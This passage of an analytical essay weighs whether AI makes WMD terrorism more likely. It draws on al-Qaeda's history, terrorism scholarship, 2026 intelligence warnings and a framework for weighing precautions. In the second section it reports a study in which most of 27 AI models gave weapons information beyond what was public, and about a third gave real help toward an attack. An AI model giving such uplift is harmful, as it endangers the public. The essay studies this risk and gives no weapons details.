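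Officials were right about al-Qaeda's intent but badly wrong about its capacity. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, describes what American forces found in Afghanistan after the 2001 attacks, including written plans, laboratories and recordings of experiments. Harmouch concludes that the group's interest was neither theoretical nor exaggerated. The low death toll does not prove that all the precautions were unnecessary. American forces killed or captured many of the people behind the chemical bombs in Iraq, and nobody knows what those people would have managed with a few more years.

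### Whether AI makes that record out of date

Those groups failed because the work was too hard, and the main reason to be more worried now is that AI and synthetic biology may be making it easier. Some groups have members who could take advantage of this. A study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks found that more than half had been to university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. In July 2026, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published research in which it put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 AI models. Fifteen gave information beyond what was public, and about a third gave real help towards an attack. Much of the alarm also comes from the heads of AI companies, who know the technology better than the politicians of 2003 knew Iraq.

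This is a serious argument, but the evidence for it is mostly about the information people can get from models. Nobody in the Tech Against Terrorism test had to carry out a model's advice. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists too, and they struggled with practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief written with the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to affect terrorism gradually. It would mainly make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning easier, while also helping the police. The evidence is largely historical. According to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, the brief notes that terrorist groups are usually short of resources and prefer reliable, affordable methods such as guns, home-made bombs and vehicles. It also describes groups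 that adapted existing technology very effectively, including ISIS with social media and Hezbollah with drones.

Other terrorism researchers also doubt that there will be a sudden change. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) found limited evidence that AI significantly improves what terrorists can do, although it can make some of their work faster and more accessible. Broekaret and Clarke criticise the assumption that a new technology's destructive uses must transform terrorism, but note that terrorists continue to experiment with emerging technologies.

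The recorded cases fit the gradual view so far. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) cites a study of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, whose members used AI to plan attacks and work on explosives. None of the 27 former members interviewed for the study described anything involving weapons of mass destruction. The article also lists a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas and a February 2026 school shooting in Canada whose attacker allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not that it made their attacks deadlier.

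The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one is mostly describing typical attacks and the other rare, catastrophic ones. Terrorism could change slowly for most groups while the chance of a catastrophe rose from, say, 0.1% to 1% a year, and the casualty record might not reveal the rise for decades. Failed plots would give an earlier sign. If AI is removing the old barriers, investigators should start to find small groups that got much further with advanced weapons than their skills would once have allowed. If investigators keep finding the same guns, vehicles and simple bombs, only now planned with a chatbot, that would support the view that terrorism is changing gradually.

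### The official warnings of 2026

In its March assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community is closer to the gradual view on terrorism. It judges that al-Qaeda and ISIS are significantly weaker than at their peaks, and that the most likely kind of attack is one by someone acting alone inside the United States. Its evidence includes the groups' loss of leaders and territory, and recent attacks such as the one in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025.

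In a passage on state weapons programmes, the document warns that advances in fields such as synthetic biology could lead to new biological threats or to accidents. Its clearest cases of chemical weapons use also involve a state. It accuses Russia's intelligence services of two assassination attempts since 2018, and Russia's army of thousands of chemical attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022.

The agencies name sources for their figures on overdose deaths, border crossings and the number of wars, but not for their judgements about AI and biotechnology. Some of their forecasts are easy to check. For example, they expect the number of missiles that threaten the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, which can be compared with the actual number that year. But no outcome could disprove a statement that biotechnology "could" lead to new threats, so it can't be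 used to test the agencies' accuracy.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, gave a much stronger warning on 5 December. Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that MI6 is tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks", including the use of AI by rogue actors to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. Metreweli cited MI6's close contact with AI laboratories, which she said gives it "an unusual and privileged view". The article mentions no group that has tried to develop such a weapon with AI. The one recent attack it mentions is a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which the prime minister had called "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later.

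CIA director John Ratcliffe responded the same day in a very different tone. According to AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), a later version of the same report, he spoke of curing diseases and improving food and water supplies, and compared AI with other technologies that need proper direction. Both agencies presumably have access to much of the same intelligence, so the contrast may reflect their governments' policies more than their evidence.

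Outside government, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* that analysts think the jihadist movement is too fractured to repeat an operation as sophisticated as September 11, but that new technologies pose equally dangerous threats. Only the first of these judgements about capacity is supported by a long record.

### False alarms, missed threats and the people who give warnings

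How much evidence a government should demand depends on what it plans to do. A precaution is worth its cost if:

Chance of attack × harm × share of harm prevented > cost of the precaution

Suppose an attack would cause £1 billion of harm, and £10 million of medical supplies would prevent half of it. The supplies are worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 2%. Just above that level, buying them is the right decision even though about 49 out of 50 such purchases will look wasteful afterwards.

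The invasion of Iraq was a different kind of precaution, because it killed people whether or not the threat was real. A government should therefore want much stronger evidence before it starts a war or detains people than before it stockpiles supplies. False alarms also do harm more slowly, since people who have heard several may ignore the next warning, and money spent on an unlikely weapon is not available for a likely one. Missed threats can do more harm than any of this, and their victims have no chance to correct the mistake.

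Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which error is more common. The U.S. Intelligence Community offers policymakers further information in a classified setting, so the public version of an assessment may omit its best evidence. After the invasion of Iraq, people discovered that the public version can also omit poor evidence. Agencies could reduce this problem without revealing sources by recording a probability for each important judgement, scoring the forecasts later, and publishing how often events they had called "likely" took place.

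Agencies have reasons both to overstate threats and to understate them. Failing to predict an attack can end careers, while a warning that comes to nothing usually does not, and an alarming threat can help justify a budget. But agencies also serve politicians. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate when presenting the American assessment that it follows a set structure of priorities (Gabbard, 2026). It discusses drugs and migration before terrorism, AI or biological weapons. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but the order isn't a reliable ranking of danger to civilians.

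AI developers can benefit from warnings that make their products sound powerful, and from reassurances that keep regulators away. They also have test results that nobody else can see, so it would be foolish to ignore what they say. Campaigners raise money and attention by describing disasters, while groups that oppose regulation have as much reason to dismiss those risks. These motives are a reason to ask everyone involved for a probability, a date and an outcome that would prove them wrong, but they don't show that any particular claim is false.
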